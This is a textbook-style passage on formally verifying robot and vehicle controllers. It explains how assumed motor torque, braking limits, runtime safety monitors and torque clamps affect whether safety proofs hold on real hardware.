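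A proof that limits impact energy may not hold for the real robot if the model understates the motor's strength. Suppose the arm link from the earlier sections starts at rest half a radian from a person, and the specification limits the energy of any impact to 22 J, whatever the controller does. With a modelled torque limit of 40 N·m, the motor can give the link at most 20 J over that distance, so the verifier passes the design. If the real joint can briefly produce 50 N·m, the link can hit the person with 25 J, which exceeds the specified limit.

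The real joint could well exceed the 40 N·m peak in the example. That limit protects the windings from overheating, and the 48 V supply could push four times the corresponding current through the motor at standstill. Saturation would reduce the resulting torque, but it would still be above 40 N·m. Unless the drive enforces the limit, a software fault could make the joint exceed it.

The cautious limits for Olympus have the same problem. They are a good basis for showing that the robot can complete a turn, because a proof that some command works has to assume the weakest motors the robot might have. But the real motors are faster than the simulated ones, so the same limits would be a bad basis for proving that the robot's legs can never move fast enough to injure somebody. A proof that no command causes harm has to assume the strongest motors the robot might have.

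### Using a range instead of a number

If engineers know only that a vehicle's brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², the model should allow 12.5 m for a stop from 10 m/s, which is the distance needed at 4 m/s². Assuming 6 m/s² gives 8.3 m and assuming the midpoint, 5 m/s², gives 10 m, and both are too short if the brakes deliver only 4 m/s².

The transition rule can contain the whole range. When the controller requests no more than 4 m/s², the vehicle gets exactly what it requested. For stronger requests, the model returns every value that the brakes might deliver:

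| Requested braking (m/s²) | Braking the model allows (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 10 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 4 to 5 | 10 to 12.5 |
| 6 or more | 4 to 6 | 8.3 to 12.5 |

The verifier has to check every possible outcome, so the weakest possible brakes determine whether the vehicle can stop before the wall, and the strongest determine whether a car behind has enough room. Both matter if the vehicle has to stop inside a loading bay 3 m long. With full braking, the vehicle could stop anywhere in a 4.2 m stretch, so it isn't guaranteed to stop inside the bay, wherever it starts braking. A steady request for 4 m/s² is better, because every brake in the range can deliver it and the vehicle stops after 12.5 m.

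For stopping distance, checking the weakest and strongest braking is enough, because stronger braking always shortens the stop. But a controller that reacts to the vehicle's motion could behave worst at an intermediate braking strength, so in general the verifier should also cover the values in between.

Modelling the limit as a range makes proofs more cautious, sometimes too cautious to be useful. With a battery between 42 and 48 V, the driving torque available to the joint in the worked example at 42 rad/s could be anything from 0 to 20 N·m, so no plan that needs driving torque at that speed would pass. If the certificate applies only while the battery supplies at least 46 V, the lower end rises to about 13 N·m, but the robot then has to check the voltage while it runs.

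### Checking the model while the robot runs

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, built a monitor that makes this kind of check for a vehicle's motion. The vehicle follows a series of waypoints, each with a speed range it must respect on arrival. An ordinary, unverified controller steers and accelerates. The monitor checks each of the controller's decisions and can replace any of them with braking at the maximum rate.

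There are two checks. The controller check happens before the vehicle carries out a decision. It requires the acceleration to lie between −B and A, the assumed braking and acceleration limits, and requires enough room to slow down afterwards. On a straight path, the condition for slowing down is

v·T + ½·a·T² + ((v + a·T)² − v_h²)/(2·B) + ε ≤ d

Here v is the current speed, a the proposed acceleration, T the longest time between decisions, v_h the highest speed allowed at the waypoint, ε the size of the zone around the waypoint, and d the distance to it. The first two terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the third is the distance needed to brake after that.

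The second check, the plant check, compares the sensed position and speed with the motion that the model allows. If the vehicle has left the corridor around its path, for example, the check fails and the vehicle brakes. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge that this braking lacks the same strong guarantee unless further assumptions hold, because the mismatch means the proof's description of the vehicle was wrong.

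If B is set higher than the real brakes can deliver, the vehicle can arrive too fast. Consider a vehicle travelling at a steady 10 m/s that must slow to 2 m/s by the time it enters a zone starting 1 m before the waypoint, with decisions every 0.1 s. With B = 6 m/s², the monitor lets it continue at 10 m/s until it is 10 m from the waypoint. With B = 4 m/s², it has to start slowing at 14 m. If an engineer enters 6 and the real brakes deliver 4, the vehicle reaches the zone at 6 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

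The plant check would detect the problem soon after braking began. After 0.1 s, the vehicle would have 8.02 m left, while stopping would take 8.35 m even with the model's stronger brakes. But a failed check triggers maximum braking, which the vehicle would already be applying.

The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions that somebody has to check on the machine:

- The brakes can deliver B.
- The time between decisions never exceeds T.
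- The sensors are accurate.
- The planner has chosen safe waypoints and speeds.

The proof holds for every positive value of the braking limit B, so engineers can enter a lower figure for worn brakes without proving anything again. The model was verified in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and the machine code generated afterwards was also proved correct. Mistakes in the monitor's software are therefore unlikely, and the remaining risk is mostly in the assumptions.

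Bohrer and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated car with a 1 m tolerance. They tried two kinds of conventional steering controller, one of them in three versions. The table gives the results for the slowest of those three versions, which had the lowest overall failure rate.

| Course | Average speed (m/s) | Controller check failed | Plant check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turns | 3.95 | 1.0% | 3.95% |
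| Medium turns | 6.32 | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| Wide, fast curves | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |

The car never broke the safety rule. The team concludes that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. That is true on the first two courses, but on the third the plant check failed two thirds of the time. Most of these failures came from differences between the simple model and the simulator's more detailed physics, and the car drifted off its ideal path at speed. The car stayed safe even when the check failed, which is encouraging, but the proof doesn't explain why. The team had not yet tested the monitor on a real robot.

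### The clamp on the motor

Most robots also clamp the motor command as a simpler protection, which can keep the motor from burning out but can also invalidate a proof.

Suppose the arm link in the worked example has to stop from 20 rad/s before it reaches a wall 0.6 rad away. The verifier passes a plan that brakes with 40 N·m and stops the link after 0.5 rad. An engineer later lowers the drive's clamp to 25 N·m to keep the motor cooler. The link now needs 0.8 rad to stop, so it hits the wall at 10 rad/s. The motor is safe throughout, but the arm no longer follows the plan that the verifier checked.

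The proof still holds if the clamp never activates. It also holds if the model includes the same clamp, because the verifier then checks the clamped motion. The Olympus team did this with torque, using the same 12 N·m cap on the robot as in training.

The original simulation left out a safeguard used in the hardware tests. The robot was tested on an unstable floating platform, so the team slowed its legs by averaging the commands over the last 20 samples. The robot rolled through 90 degrees in 0.96 seconds in the original simulation, but took 2.6 seconds on the platform. Adding an equivalent filter to the simulation made the simulated and hardware times comparable, so the filter probably caused most of the gap. A proof that the robot could complete the turn in 1.5 seconds would have been valid for the original simulation but wrong about the robot on the platform.

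Spot's power limiter is also a clamp, and outside researchers can't reproduce it exactly without knowing its details. They could model it cautiously by assuming that, whenever the total requested power exceeds the limit, each joint might receive any torque between zero and its request. This would be safe for proving that a movement succeeds, but it would probably rule out many movements that Spot can do.

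A reliable clamp does help prove that an impact stays within its energy limit. If the drive always holds the worked joint to 40 N·m, the link in the impact example can't arrive with more than 20 J, which is under the 22 J limit. Lowering the clamp to 25 N·m adds margin to this proof but breaks the proof that the arm stops before the wall. The team has to check the stopping plan again after changing the clamp, even if the policy and its software are unchanged.
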